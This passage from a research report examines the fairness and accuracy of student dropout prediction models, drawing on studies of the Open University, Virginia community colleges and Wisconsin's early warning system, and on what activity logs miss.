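| Mediator | Poverty and missing assignments | Unchanged or slightly lower | Remains |
| Proxy | Family income and postcode | Slightly lower | Mostly remains |
| Distorted measure | Home language and a test in English | Falls, unless the hidden cause is also recorded | Appears or grows |

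Chance can also produce a gap. If the training data contain five students from one country and all five happened to fail, the model may treat that nationality as a sign of risk. A model without demographic attributes will also underestimate risk in a group where an unrecorded harmful circumstance is more common.

A college seldom knows which pattern it has. In clean cases the data can help, because among students with the same income a mediator still predicts dropout and a pure proxy does not. But a postcode can also mean a two-hour bus journey, which makes it partly a mediator, and an unrecorded cause can make a proxy look like a mediator. The distinction matters because a college has a strong case for deleting a pure proxy and a weaker one for deleting a mediator such as missing assignments, which staff can act on. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *What fairness metrics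 can really tell you*, criticise researchers who use measures such as demographic parity without discussing the choice, and argue that the right measure depends on how the data arose, what the prediction is for, and moral beliefs.

### Group gaps after removal

To see how much of the gap survives in practice, Cohausz and colleagues calculated a demographic parity ratio for every attribute in their four datasets. They took the share of each group that received the favourable prediction, such as a pass, and divided the lowest share by the highest. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a common rule of thumb, borrowed from legal rules on discrimination, treats anything below 0.8 as a warning. For the Colombian and Portuguese data, where the model predicts a mark, they divided average predicted marks instead. These are their results for boosted trees, where the blind model uses only study records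 and activity:

| | Colombia | Portugal | Kuwait and Jordan | Open University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio, aware model | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Average ratio, blind model | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Lowest ratio for any attribute, blind model | 0.48 (school attended) | 0.74 (age) | 0.33 (place of birth) | 0.65 (earlier qualification) |
| Attributes with a ratio below 0.8, blind model | 2 of 25 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

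Removing the demographic attributes made a substantial difference only in the data from Kuwait and Jordan, the smallest of the four datasets. There, the ratio for the attribute recording which parent is responsible for the pupil rose from 0.30 to 0.63. In the Open University data, the largest change was for earlier qualification, from 0.61 to 0.65. Gender was hardly a problem in that dataset, since its ratio was 0.97 in the model without demographic attributes.

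The averages understate the unfairness to particular groups because they include many attributes that hardly affect the outcome. The ratio also depends on whether the researchers count predicted passes or flagged students. Suppose the model predicts a pass for 90% of the best-qualified students. At a ratio of 0.65, it predicts a pass for 58.5% of the least qualified. It would then flag 10% of one group and 41.5% of the other, so an adviser would see a fourfold difference although a ratio of 0.65 looks moderate.

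Removing demographic attributes widened one gap in the Portuguese data. The ratio between pupils with short and long journeys to school fell from 0.87 to 0.80 with boosted trees and from 0.84 to 0.82 with a regression. Cohausz and colleagues suspect that journey time distorts a recorded variable such as study time without affecting the final mark. That is possible, but they picked out the largest change among 17 attributes in a fairly small dataset, so chance could also explain it.

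They still recommend leaving the attributes out of the model so that students with equal records get equal predictions, and they want institutions to keep collecting the attributes to check the results. The measurements support removal as a way to stop direct use of group membership, but they give little reason to expect that it will even out the flags across groups.

### What it costs to remove the gap as well

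A developer who wants equal flag rates could also delete every variable that reveals group membership. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, reports that lenders who delete such proxies usually lose accuracy. In student data the loss could be large, because grades and activity are the best predictors and also differ between groups.

The smallest possible loss can be calculated. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, build on earlier work on fair regression to show what a model must give up if it cannot see a student's group and its average prediction has to be the same for two groups. Let *z* be everything the model may use about a student. The best prediction is then the average outcome among students with the same *z*. The other symbols are:

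- *p*₀ and *p*₁, the shares of students in group 0 and group 1
- Δ, the average of the best prediction in group 1 minus its average in group 0
- *q*, the probability that a student with a given *z* belongs to group 1
- *R*², the share of the variation in group membership that *z* accounts for, from 0 if the record reveals nothing about the group to 1 if it reveals everything

Removing the gap adds at least this much to the average squared error:

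*p*₀ × *p*₁ × Δ² / *R*²

The model cannot subtract the same amount from the score of every member of group 1, because group membership is not one of its inputs. It can only lower the scores of students whose records resemble those of group 1 and raise the others. Changing each score by −(Δ/*R*²)(*q* − *p*₁) does this with the least added error. Since the original prediction was the best available, any change increases the mean squared error by the average square of the change. The variance of *q* is *p*₀*p*₁*R*², so the increase is *p*₀*p*₁Δ²/*R*².

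Suppose that 33.5% of students live in deprived areas, that the best prediction puts their average dropout risk 10 percentage points above that of other students, and that *R*² is 0.10. The minimum price is

0.665 × 0.335 × 0.10² / 0.10 ≈ 0.022

If 31% of students withdraw, a model that gives everyone a risk of 31% has an average squared error of 0.214. A model that explains a fifth of that variation reduces the error by 0.043, and removing the gap would undo about half of that improvement. In this example Δ/*R*² equals 1, so a student's predicted risk drops by one percentage point for every point by which her probability of living in a deprived area exceeds 33.5%. If her record makes that probability 60%, her predicted risk drops by 26.5 points, even if she lives in a prosperous area.

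Halving the gap increases error by about 0.006, a quarter of the increase from removing it entirely. If the model used group membership, its *R*² would be 1, and removing the same 10-point gap would increase error by only 0.002, a tenth of the increase for the blind model. But it would do so by giving different scores to students with identical records, which blindness is meant to prevent.

The added error stays limited even when records reveal almost nothing about the group, because Δ shrinks along with *R*², and a model with no information about the group predicts no gap. The added error can never exceed the variance of the best prediction, which is the model's entire improvement over predicting the overall average for everyone. It approaches that limit when the variables that predict the outcome are the same ones that distinguish the groups.

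### The Open University data

Hounzinhin and colleagues found something close to that limit in the Open University data. They used 27,814 students with a known deprivation band and treated the 33.5% from the most deprived areas as one group. Their model predicted each student's average assessment score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result concerns marks and not dropout. By the final week they followed, students from deprived areas were 0.048 behind the others, and the original model predicted a gap of 0.047. After the researchers removed the group information from the model, it predicted that students from deprived areas were 0.001 ahead, although the real gap was unchanged.

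They then calculated how much predictive variance is lost when the best linear predictions of the following week's average are equalised across groups. The records explained only 1.6% of the variation in who lived in a deprived area, yet equalising the predictions for this attribute lost 0.0245 of a total predictive variance of 0.031. The loss was 0.0246 on students outside the training data. Equalising for gender lost only 0.0023, because the variables that revealed a student's gender had little to do with marks.

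When they deleted the group information without refitting the model, the error for the deprivation comparison rose about elevenfold. Most of that increase reflects the target, an average of past marks that barely changes from week to week, so the original model could carry it forward. In weeks when a new mark arrived, the error rose by only about 70%.

Deleting group information inside a model may not remove the gap between its predictions for different groups. Hounzinhin and colleagues also trained a neural network on answers to maths questions from Eedi, an online learning platform, without telling it which pupils were eligible for financial support. It still predicted that eligible pupils would do worse. After they erased the group signal from the network's internal record of each pupil, 61% of the predicted gap remained, because the network still used the topic of the next question, and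 the two groups tended to get questions on different topics. Correcting the final predictions removed nearly all of the gap but raised the average squared error by 0.021.

### When a hidden gap misdirects help

The added error consistently raises or lowers each group's scores. In the worked example, removing the 10-point gap lowers the average risk score of students from deprived areas by 6.7 points and raises that of the others by 3.4. If the original scores were accurate, the university now underestimates the risk of students from deprived areas, who leave more often, and a fixed threshold will tend to flag fewer of them and more of the others. Hounzinhin and colleagues make the same point about automated tutors, which offer less help, set exercises that are too hard and end practice too early when they overestimate pupils who are behind.

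Whether removing demographic attributes does harm depends on how the institution allocates help. Hounzinhin and colleagues simulated a tutor with two groups of students and a fixed amount of help. When the tutor aimed only to raise average knowledge, removing the group information changed nothing, because the best plan gave almost everyone the same help. When the tutor also tried to limit individual disadvantage, removing it lowered average knowledge by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and widened the gap between the groups from 0.29 to 0.42. These results come from the researchers' own simulator, so they illustrate a mechanism but do not measure its size in schools. The researchers recommend keeping the prediction accurate for each group and putting any fairness requirement into the rule that decides who gets help.

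This argument assumes that the gap in recorded outcomes reflects a real difference between groups. The loss in accuracy is measured against those outcomes, so if biased marking created part of the gap, some of the calculated loss is not real.

### What a college can change in a vendor's model

All of these remedies require access to the model, and many colleges have none. According to McConvey and colleagues, some colleges buy a finished product, such as EAB's Navigate360, while others use a platform such as DataRobot that chooses and builds the model automatically. Contracts generally forbid the college to inspect or alter the model. At the Ontario college, the staff responsible for the predictions could not adjust the algorithm the platform selected, and could try to improve the model only by adding data.

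The vendor decides which variables to use, what counts as success and what the training optimises. The college cannot delete a proxy, retrain without an attribute or correct the training label. It still has the scores and its own records of each student's group, and it controls the threshold and how its advisers spend their time. Researchers therefore often recommend adjusting the scores or flags after the model has produced them.

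McConvey and colleagues tested six such adjustments. They had 168,550 records of students in their first semester, 97,599 domestic and 70,951 international, and trained a copy of the kind of model the college uses on half of them. They then treated the copy as locked, as a vendor's model would be. Unlike a blind model, it used age, gender, funding source and first-generation status as predictors. The adjustments were:

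- **GetFair** sets one new threshold for all students, weighing fairness against accuracy.
- **Decoupled classifiers** convert scores into predictions separately for each group.
- **Reject option** switches predictions near the threshold, in favour of the group it treats as disadvantaged and against the others.
- **Modification with bias scores** switches predictions that look most affected by group membership, within a limit on the gap between groups.
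- **Bias mitigation** estimates how each prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and switches some predictions in the group it treats as disadvantaged.
- **Group-balanced thresholds** give each group its own threshold so that about half of its members get a prediction of success.

The researchers also tried a seventh method, but it handles only two groups at a time and would have needed months of computing for a single comparison.

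The table shows the results for domestic and international students among the 42,138 records kept for testing. The "missed" columns give shares of the students who did not succeed.

| | Predictions changed | Flagged, domestic | Flagged, international | Missed, domestic | Missed, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| GetFair | 942 | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
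| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 1,141 | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Modification with bias scores | 76 | 24.4% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation | 706 | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 15,485 | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Only the group-balanced thresholds brought the flag rates close together, and they did it by flagging more than half of all students. McConvey and colleagues estimate that each adviser at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers would then have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. GetFair narrowed the difference in flag rates by flagging fewer domestic students, so more struggling domestic students went unflagged.

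### Why two adjustments favoured the group already ahead

Reject option and bias mitigation both widened the difference in flag rates between international and domestic students. The researchers' implementations treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. Bias mitigation switched 706 predictions from failure to success, all for international students.

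Receiving fewer flags benefits students only if being flagged is a burden. The model was already missing a larger share of struggling international students than of struggling domestic ones, and the switch made this worse. A rough calculation from the published error rates suggests that about 580 of the 706 students who lost their flags did not complete their programmes. If a flag brings help, the adjustment harmed the international students it was supposed to favour.

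McConvey and colleagues repeated the test with a different rule, which treated the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Reject option then reduced the difference in flag rates from 16 to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions. Neither rule establishes who is disadvantaged in any wider sense, and a college would have to decide that before choosing an adjustment.

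The gender results show that an adjustment can satisfy a fairness measure while serving students worse. Modification with bias scores made false-alarm rates almost equal, at 0.2% of successful women and 0.5% of successful men, by removing large numbers of flags. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", in which the figures on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. The adjustments also did little for the smallest gender category, which combines non-binary students with those whose gender the college did not know. Only 42 of these students were in the test data, too few for reliable estimates.

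These results come from one college and a copy of its model, so the exact rates may not hold for a commercial product. The mistake about group size could recur wherever a college applies a ready-made adjustment without checking which group it treats as disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues want contracts to require vendors to disclose their variables and training data, submit to regular audits and let the college have the model retrained. They acknowledge that many colleges lack the expertise to write such terms and, because a few companies dominate the market, the bargaining power to obtain them. A college could hire more advisers without any vendor's consent, which would let it lower the threshold for everyone and miss fewer students in every group.

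## Does including the attributes help the groups concerned?

Including demographic attributes can change which students a model flags for advisers, even when its accuracy stays the same. Whether this helps a group depends on how being flagged affects a student. A group benefits from having more of its members flagged if staff respond with tutoring, money or time, but from having fewer flagged if the main effect is to lower teachers' expectations or make students feel out of place.

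Suppose a college gives its 100 adviser slots to the students with the highest risk scores. Adding first-generation status to the model takes ten first-generation students off the list and puts ten others on it.

| | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation students on the list | 60 | 50 |
| Of these, students who would leave without help | 30 | 26 |
| Other students on the list | 40 | 50 |
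| Of these, students who would leave without help | 20 | 24 |

Both lists contain 50 students who would leave, so they are equally accurate. The change removes ten first-generation students from the list, four of whom would leave and six of whom would stay. If being listed brings useful help, the change is unfair to first-generation students, because ten fewer of them get that help. If being listed mostly brings stigma, the change is fairer to them, because ten fewer of them bear it.

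Researchers have described both benefits and harms. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, point out that a model can predict worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic students, and so fail a statistical test of fairness, yet help them get more financial aid. Four researchers who studied Virginia's community colleges wrote in Education Next (2021) that flagging a student could be good if the help works, but could also damage the student's sense of belonging, which matters for staying enrolled. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, so on that view adding or removing an attribute hardly matters.

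Whether being flagged as at risk benefits or burdens a student depends partly on how the institution uses the flag. A confidential list for advisers who call to offer a grant is closer to a benefit, while a red label that every teacher can see is closer to a burden.

### Ranking shifts at the large American university

Yu and colleagues found the aware and blind models equally accurate. They also ranked the 2018 entrants by risk under each model and counted how many places each student moved between the two lists. In the table, a positive number means that a group rose on the risk list when the model included the attributes. The lists covered about 14,000 campus students and 7,000 online students.

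| | Dropout rate, campus | Average change in place, campus | Dropout rate, online | Average change in place, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation | 17.9% | −62.1 | 43.7% | +18.6 |
| Not first-generation | 13.5% | +27.2 | 44.1% | −13.9 |
| High financial need | 17.0% | −7.0 | 45.8% | −60.0 |
| Low financial need | 12.8% | +6.8 | 40.5% | +104.5 |
| Minority (not Asian or white) | 16.8% | −22.8 | 46.6% | −0.9 |
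| Asian or white | 13.7% | +13.0 | 42.4% | +0.5 |
| Men | 15.6% | −15.1 | 49.5% | −88.4 |
| Women | 14.0% | +15.9 | 40.7% | +50.5 |

Online students with high financial need left more often than the others, yet the aware model moved them down the risk list. This is probably because, among past students with the same grades and credits, those with high need were slightly more likely to return. A model that included financial need would then lower their risk scores.

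Yu and colleagues call the shifts fairer because risk scores rose for groups with lower dropout rates and fell for groups with higher rates. They describe the attributes as "working against existing inequities", which fits if a high score is a burden. But they also say such a model is meant to let staff reach students early and offer support, and for that purpose the attributes gave lower priority to the groups that drop out most often.

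Few students would have been affected. If students near the threshold moved as far as their group's average, roughly 20 of about 2,500 flagged students on campus would have been first-generation students who lost a flag. Online, about 40 of about 2,700 would have been students with high need who lost one. The choice of algorithm can matter far more. In the Virginia data that Education Next describes, only 60% of the students whom a linear regression rated as high risk were also rated as high risk by XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees.

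A better defence of the shifts is that the aware scores may be more accurate. If so, the students who moved down were at less risk than the blind model predicted, and the slots went to students who needed them more. Confirming this would require a calibration check in each group, which Yu and colleagues did not report.

It is also hard to predict from their results how far a group will shift. They report larger shifts where the gap in dropout rates is larger. But among three comparisons with gaps of about four percentage points, the standardised shift was 0.38 for first-generation status on campus, 0.06 for financial need on campus and 0.01 for minority status online. The standardised shift is the difference between two groups divided by the spread among students.

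### Who loses support at the margin in Virginia

Adding race had the opposite effect in one of the two logistic regressions that Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, built for Virginia's community colleges. The first used 5.2 million course enrolments to predict whether a student would earn at least a C in a course. The second predicted whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years, which 34% did. The basic versions included attributes such as age but not race, which Bird and colleagues then added as a test.

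The researchers examined who would get help if colleges contacted every student below some cut-off in predicted success. Among the 30% of students with the lowest predicted success in the course model, 53.8% of white students went on to pass, compared with 47.2% of Black students. Some Black students just above the cut-off were therefore at greater risk than white students just below it. To measure this gap, the researchers replaced the selected white student with the highest predicted success with the unselected Black student with the lowest, and repeated the swap until the two selected groups succeeded at equal rates. With a cut-off at the lowest tenth, they had to add 23.3% more Black students and remove 14% of the white students. The share of all Black students who would get help rose from 14.1% to 17.3%.

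The size of the problem varies with the cut-off. In the course model, the number of Black students selected had to rise by between 23% and 25% at every cut-off the researchers used. In the degree model, the increase was large at strict cut-offs but only 4.4% when they selected the lower half. Bird and colleagues report that the bias was nearly four times as large at the lowest tenth as at the lower half. In the journal version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), the ratio is more than five, and the course model shows the reverse pattern. A college that used the degree model to help only a few students would therefore pass over more Black students relative to the number it helped.

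The swapping method probably overstates the bias. If Black students are more concentrated among the very lowest scores, the selected Black students will succeed less often than the selected white ones even when every score is accurate. This matters most for the degree model, whose scores appeared better calibrated in the lower half. The evidence of bias is stronger for the course model, because white students succeeded more often than Black students at nearly every score level.

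### Why false alarms can point the other way

By error rates alone, the Virginia models seem instead to exaggerate the risk of Black students. The course model identified 52.4% of the white students who did not pass, and the share for Black students was 15% higher. It also wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black students who passed than of the white students who passed. An invented example shows how this can happen even when Black students are at a disadvantage at the cut-off. Groups A and B have 100 students each, and a blind model flags everyone with a score of 55%.

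| | Group A, score 55% | Group A, score 25% | Group B, score 55% | Group B, score 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 25 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Students who fail | 10 | 15 | 45 | 10 |
| Actual risk | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Flagged | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The model underestimates the risk of every student in B. For example, the 25 students in B with a score of 25% have the same actual risk as the 25 students in A with a score of 55%, but only the students in A get a flag. Someone looking only at the error rates could conclude that the model is too pessimistic about B. It misses 60% of the failing students in A and 18% of those in B, and it raises false alarms for 20% of the successful students in A and 67% of those in B. Group B has more false alarms because more of its students are at high risk.

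If being flagged helps students, the students at the cut-off matter most, because they gain or lose a slot when a college changes its model. The 30 successful students in group B who are flagged matter more if being flagged is a burden.

The same distinction affects how to read the results of Gándara and colleagues. They used a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, and predicted which of those who attended a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to leave high school. The predictors included demographic characteristics, presumably including race. Among students who graduated, the models more often predicted failure for those who were Black or Hispanic. Methods that built fairness into training narrowed the gaps in predictions between groups, but no method eliminated them.

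Those results show that the models raised false alarms more often for Black and Hispanic students. They don't show whether a college using the models would give those students too much or too little help at the cut-off. They also don't isolate the effect of using race as a predictor, because the study tested ways of correcting bias and was not designed to compare models with and without race.

### What adding race changed in Virginia

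Adding race to the course model reduced the bias against Black students at the cut-off and barely changed overall accuracy. The coefficient for being Black was −0.3 on the log-odds of passing. If the variable is coded as 0 or 1, a Black student would have about a 53% predicted chance of passing when a white student with the same record has a 60% chance. More Black students would then fall below the cut-off and get help.

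In the degree model, the weight on race was only −0.03, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and adding race slightly increased the bias. Fitting separate models for Black and white students increased it considerably at most cut-offs. If flags bring help, including race benefited Black students only in the course model. The results differed even though the same researchers built both models from the same records, so a college cannot assume that a result for one prediction will hold for another.

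The effect would reverse if a college used the scores to select its most promising students, for example for an honours programme. Bird and colleagues found that, among students with high predicted chances of completing a degree, Black students completed less often than white students with the same score. The blind model would therefore favour Black students in that selection.

Part of the bias seems to come from missing information. Black students were more likely to be in their first term, when a college has no earlier grades to use, and the bias was more than twice as large among first-term students as among returning ones. Bird and colleagues found little evidence that the bias arose because Black students chose different courses or because there were fewer of them in the training data. They suggest adding high school records or a survey at enrolment. Race may improve the course model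 partly because it stands in for this kind of information.

### Wisconsin's early warning system

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used race and income. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils with a green, yellow or red label beside each name, according to The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). According to the state education department's page *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the variables also included attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test scores, and demographic attributes and the school attended helped to compare each pupil with the most similar earlier pupils.

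Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the risk labels against the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with just under 70% of those labelled high risk and about 90% of pupils statewide. The labels therefore helped predict graduation, but most pupils labelled high risk still graduated on time. Some may have done so because the label brought them help, but the estimated effect of the label is too small to explain most of these false alarms.

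The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (April 2023) reported that pupils found the high-risk labels stigmatising and discouraging, and that staff had received little training in how the system produced them. Two Black pupils later wrote in The Markup that they were shocked that skin colour had contributed to the label, especially as the algorithm was often wrong.

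Perdomo and colleagues found that the system gave white pupils lower scores than non-white pupils at equal risk. Among pupils in groups where 80% actually graduated on time, white pupils had a predicted chance of graduating of around 35%, and non-white pupils closer to 60%. A school that helped pupils in order, starting with the lowest scores, would reach the white pupils first. The pattern held across the whole range of scores, and there were similar gaps by disability and by eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches. The system could therefore stigmatise many non-white pupils who would graduate and also put non-white pupils who needed help behind white pupils at equal risk.

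This happened in a model that included race, so including an attribute does not ensure that scores mean the same thing in every group. Perdomo and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they recommend correcting the scores by group. The cause may be the age of the training data, since the 2020–21 model for eighth grade was trained on data from pupils who had been in that grade between 2011 and 2016.

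Criticism grew in September 2023, when the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, argued that existing civil rights laws should protect pupils from racial discrimination. It used The Markup's reporting on Wisconsin as an example, according to *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023). The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to district administrators, the department said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students, but did not mention race or accuracy. In August 2026 it still said on its website that it was evaluating the system's future.

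### Whether the labels helped pupils graduate

Wisconsin also provides evidence on whether being flagged helps pupils. The department labeled pupils high-risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually about three points, was below 78.5. With a three-point margin, a pupil scoring 75.4 gets the label and a practically identical pupil scoring 75.6 does not. Perdomo and colleagues compared the graduation rates of pupils just above and below this line, a method called regression discontinuity. Any jump in graduation rates at the line should be an effect of the label.

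Moving from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The researchers restricted the analysis to districts that logged in to the system at least once a year and found no clear difference in the effect for non-white or low-income pupils.

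The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, reported that the system had no effect on graduation for pupils labelled high risk. The published estimates are less definite and are consistent with either a useful benefit or none. They also make a large harm to graduation unlikely for pupils near the cutoff. But they measure the combined effect of help and stigma, so a small gain from tutoring could have offset a small loss from discouragement. They also do not cover pupils far below the cutoff, or harm that does not show up in graduation rates.

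Other evidence on early warning systems is similarly weak. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 schools that the US Department of Education began in 2014. After a year, schools randomly chosen to use an early warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

The researchers then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on school and district data, such as size, spending, average test scores and median income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils whose data had not been used in training, and looked at the 11% each model rated least likely to graduate. In the full model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the other model's group.

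Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference would not matter in practice. Each group contains about 4,400 pupils, so help that raised every pupil's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points would produce about 220 extra graduates in either group. This assumes that help works equally well for everyone. If it instead enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, helping the full model's group would produce about 215 extra graduates, and helping the school-based model's group would produce 176. But the pupils whom the school-based model selected had better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help.

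Choosing schools instead of pupils would allow a school to get smaller classes or more counsellors without marking any child as a likely dropout. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. More than two thirds of the pupils at these five schools are Black or Hispanic, so extra money for the schools would reach those groups without predictions about individual pupils. The school-based model still used the racial make-up of districts as a predictor, but classmates share a district, so this cannot lower a teacher's opinion of one pupil compared with another.

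Selecting pupils by school would miss some who need help. About 10% of pupils in the test attended schools that the school-based model did not select, even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues expect these schools to have more staff time for struggling pupils. A state could also rely on teachers there to identify these pupils, since they already know who is absent or failing.

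## What activity logs leave out and how much it matters

An activity log records that a student has stopped clicking but not the reason, which teachers often know. The most direct evidence of what logs leave out comes from the Open University, where researchers asked students why confident predictions about them were wrong.

### Confident errors at the Open University

Every week the university predicts which students will submit their next assignment. Each module has its own boosted-tree model, trained on the module's previous run. The model combines the activity log with facts known when the module starts, including earlier results, demographic attributes, the number of modules the student is taking and whether she is repeating this one.

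eSTEeM's final report on the project describes 50,442 predictions about 36,352 students on 17 introductory science and technology modules between 2017 and 2019. All date from two weeks before the first assignment was due, when tutors still had time to act. The researchers kept the 38,073 predictions in which the model was at least 85% confident. Above that level, the model's confidence matched the outcomes, and just below it the match was worse.

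| | Student submitted | Student did not submit |
|---|---|---|
| Model expected submission | 33,512 | 1,507 |
| Model expected no submission | 383 | 2,671 |

About 95% of these predictions were right, but the model confidently predicted a submission in 1,507 (36%) of the 4,178 cases where the student submitted nothing. These errors resemble a risk model's failure to flag at-risk students, and the 383 errors in the opposite direction resemble false alarms, although the model predicted submission of a single assignment, not failure or withdrawal.

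The researchers looked for patterns in the errors, using activity from the weeks after the prediction. Of 212 students who were predicted not to submit but were active on the platform in the final week, 164 submitted. Of the 115 who were also under 37 and had at least A levels, the usual English school-leaving qualification, 101 submitted. The researchers suggest that younger and better-qualified students find it easier to catch up at the last minute.

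Rules of this kind accounted for about half of the false alarms but fewer than a fifth of the missed students. The only clear pattern among the missed students was a sharp drop in activity in the last week, on modules where students were usually busy. These patterns could not have improved the original predictions because they depend on what students did afterwards. A later prediction would probably be more accurate but would leave tutors less time to help.

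### What the students said

The researchers then emailed 527 students from the autumn 2019 intake about whom the model had made a confident error. They offered gift vouchers and interviewed 27 students, about 5%. Thirteen of these had unexpectedly not submitted:

- Four had trouble with funding, usually a late student loan.
- Four were taking 120 credits and put this module off until a later intake.
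- One withdrew because of family responsibilities, which also affected two of the students above.
- Four had other reasons, such as illness, poor internet access or an assignment worth only 7% of the coursework mark.

The other 14 had submitted although the model predicted they would not. Six caught up at the last minute after problems such as illness, a late loan or a broken computer. Five worked mostly offline or from other sources, four already knew the material, and two had dropped another module. Some gave more than one reason.

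Thirteen interviews are far too few to estimate how common each cause is. Even if the 13 students were a random sample, finding four with funding problems would be compatible with a true share from about 9% to 61%. The sample was not random, though. *Explaining Errors in Predictions of At-Risk Students in Distance Learning Education* (Hlosta, Papathoma and Herodotou, 2020) reports on the first 12 interviews, and those students were older than the invited group and had done better in earlier courses. Students in the worst difficulty may have been the least likely to reply.

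eSTEeM's conclusion that the causes had nothing to do with the model's data is a little too strong. The model already had each student's credit load and knew whether she was repeating the module. It did not know whether a student with two modules was coping with both, or what a repeating student remembered.

Some of the errors were also less serious than they look. At least three of the 14 students flagged in error later failed the module or its exam, so a tutor who contacted them because of the flag would not have wasted the call. Two of the 13 who did not submit went on to pass. Tutors had contacted two of the students who caught up, and if the flag prompted those calls and the calls helped, the predictions were wrong because tutors acted on them.

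### Facts the university already held

One student in the interviews lost her place on 12 December because her funding had not arrived. Five days later, the loan body wrote that it would pay her fees. She assumed she could not re-register and stopped studying.

The university had information about that loan application, but the model did not use it. In 2020 eSTEeM reported that, for the autumn intake, the university was adding to the model whether the student had applied for a loan, the status of the application, and which UK nation's fees applied. Early results suggested that the funding data mattered most at the start of a module. A tutor could also see from this data that an active student with no loan needs financial advice rather than help with the coursework. But *Predictive learning analytics in online education* (Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues, 2022) still lists loan information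 among sources that "could be integrated" into predictions, so it is unclear whether the change became permanent or how much accuracy it added.

The model left out or only partly used other helpful information in the university's systems. It did not use a student's progress in her other modules. It used deadline extensions only for later assignments, and for three of the interviewed students, no extension appeared in the data.

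Some institutions hold much more than activity logs. The variables in *Students Success Modeling* (2023) include risk of homelessness, use of food stamps, loan totals, driving distance to campus and the number of relatives in college. Cruder indicators of students' circumstances can be informative too. Rodríguez-Muñiz, Bernardo and colleagues found in *Dropout and transfer paths* (2019) that whether students studied part time or full time mattered for dropout, and part-time study is often a sign of paid work.

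Many of students' circumstances are never recorded in any database. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* notes that models often omit campus climate and family support because institutions do not collect data on them, although they may matter especially to students from racial minorities. Advisers learn about some of these circumstances by talking to students. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, one adviser's notes describe a student whose refund had gone to the wrong bank. Other notes mention a student living with friends and family, and another who had no books and had lost a place on courses because of unpaid fees. Some of the advisers' actions were associated with worse outcomes for students, which the study attributes to advisers choosing students in trouble whom the risk algorithm had missed.

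An unrecorded circumstance can still affect the activity log. SoLAR describes an Open University student, Emma, who had personal difficulties after giving birth. The predictions alerted her teacher, who gave her an extension, and she finished the course with 80%. The model did not need a record of the birth to flag her. Logs are weakest when trouble comes before any change in behaviour, as it did for the student whose funding arrived too late and who kept studying until the university removed her.

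### Study outside the platform

Students can also work hard in ways the platform cannot record. Some of the Open University students studied from printed books or downloaded materials, because they travelled or preferred to, and opened the website only to prepare and submit the assignment. One whose first language was not English used audio recordings from elsewhere. Two asked other students questions on WhatsApp because replies in the module forum were slow. The earlier example of students who download everything and never log in was invented, but it resembles how some real students study.

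The effect of working from print on predictions depends on how common it was in the training data. If many past students on a module worked from print and passed, the model learns to treat few clicks as a weak sign of risk there, but if only a few did, it wrongly flags later students who do the same. Staff could correct this by asking one harmless question at the start of a module. eSTEeM proposed asking students whether they preferred printed or online materials.

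The Open University interviews took place before AI chatbots were in wide use. A student who now asks a chatbot about a difficult passage, instead of posting in the forum or rereading the page, leaves fewer clicks and looks less engaged. A chatbot could also make a student look less at risk than she is, if she uses it to write a competent assignment that she barely understands. The interviews cannot show how often either happens or how much it has weakened models trained on older cohorts. Retraining on recent cohorts would help with the first problem but less with the second, because no variable in the log separates assignments that students understood from those they didn't.

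### Course design

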